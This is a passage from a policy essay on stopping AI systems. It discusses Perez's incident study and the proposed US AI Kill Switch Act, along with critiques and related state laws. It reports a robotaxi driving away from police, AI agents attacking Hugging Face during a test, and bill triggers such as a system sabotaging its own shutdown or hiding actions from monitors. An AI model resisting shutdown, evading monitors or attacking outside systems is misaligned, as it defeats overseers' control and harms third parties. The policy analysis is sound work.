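The overall 80 percent is less secure because it depends heavily on one decision. Perez's rules automatically classified deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as missing authority. Both models cited that rule in 249 of the 506 cases where authority was missing. If those cases counted as missing technology instead, the share would fall to about 41 percent. Perez reports this dependence, and it hardly affects the result for physical harm.

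The two models agreed in 80 percent of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. They could also be wrong when they agreed: Perez rechecked 24 such cases, which he had deliberately chosen for their difficulty, and changed the answers in five. The database also has gaps, because a stop that quietly prevented harm is unlikely to make the news.

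Systems that resisted being stopped were very rare. Perez found two, and one is doubtful. A Cruise taxi drove away from a police officer in San Francisco in 2022, but the company said it was moving to a safer place to pull over. But the data end before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, so they provide little evidence about the newest agents.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The attack on Hugging Face led US Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to introduce the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The bill includes both a duty to build a stop and a power to order its use. Perez found these two elements missing in different kinds of incident.

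Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Act would require developers to be able to block users, reduce a system's computing power, disable particular abilities or shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order such measures after an incident, in proportion to the danger. Incidents that could trigger an order include a system sabotaging its own shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors, or causing at least ten deaths or 100 million dollars of damage through unintended behaviour. The developer would carry out the order itself, and officials could check that it had.

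Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill covers only systems that cost more than 100 million dollars in computing to develop and earn at least 500 million a year. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) lists fines of up to 2 million dollars a day, or 20 million for defying an emergency order. The bill was still in committee on 26 November 2026. Lieu wants the House to pass it before the current Congress ends in early January, because otherwise he would have to introduce it again.

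Critics doubt that the bill would help in an emergency. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law immediately against a cyber-intrusion. The Fable case suggests that an order can take effect quickly, but finding out that one is needed takes longer. In July, OpenAI took days to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and under the bill a company would have 15 days to report an incident.

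The bill might not cover the attack that inspired it. Broadband Breakfast points out that it applies to systems offered to outside users and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack began during a test of an unreleased model. This seems a serious mistake, because developers often test their most capable models before releasing them. Congress could correct it by covering any test that affects outside systems.

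The central trigger also depends on the developer's intentions. The Straits Times' *AI 'kill switch' Bill floated by US House lawmakers* reports that a "loss-of-control scenario" is a risky action that the developer did not intend. The developer knows its own intentions best, but it has an interest in saying that it intended whatever the system did. A trigger based on effects, such as deaths or unauthorised access to a computer, would be easier for others to check.

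Thierer also fears that officials would misuse the power, and that companies would do only what the law required when they might otherwise have competed on safety. Any minimum standard carries the second risk, but that is a weak reason to have no standard, since a company that competes on safety today may stop when doing so becomes expensive.

Officials' misuse of the power to stop systems is a stronger concern, but a law with defined triggers could restrain officials as well as empower them, because the government has already stopped two models without a dedicated law and without publishing its evidence. The bill would let a company ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, get a decision within five days and then go to court, while the order stayed in force. Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting.

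California's legislature passed a related bill, SB 1047, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model and all the copies they controlled, and to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. California has since passed a law that makes large developers report serious safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Neither law lets the officials who receive a report stop the system.

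Perez would go further than the federal bill by letting an agency give orders to companies that host models, supply computing power or carry agents' requests. Such an order could stop an agent whose operator is unknown or refuses to cooperate. It would have to name the activity to be stopped, give reasons, expire after a short time and state the conditions for restarting, to limit the damage to other customers. But a computing provider, like a chip with an off-switch, might be unable to stop the dangerous agent without stopping others. Perez also wants hospitals, banks and utilities to be able to maintain a minimum service without AI, which would make a wide stop less dangerous.

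To improve the evidence, he proposes that deployers report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, instead of informing the provider first, as the AI Act requires. A credible report would oblige the authority to investigate and give a reasoned decision by a deadline. He also wants outside evaluators to have a legal right to inspect models and challenge a developer's findings. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit independent evaluators voluntarily, but only contracts with the companies would guarantee their access.
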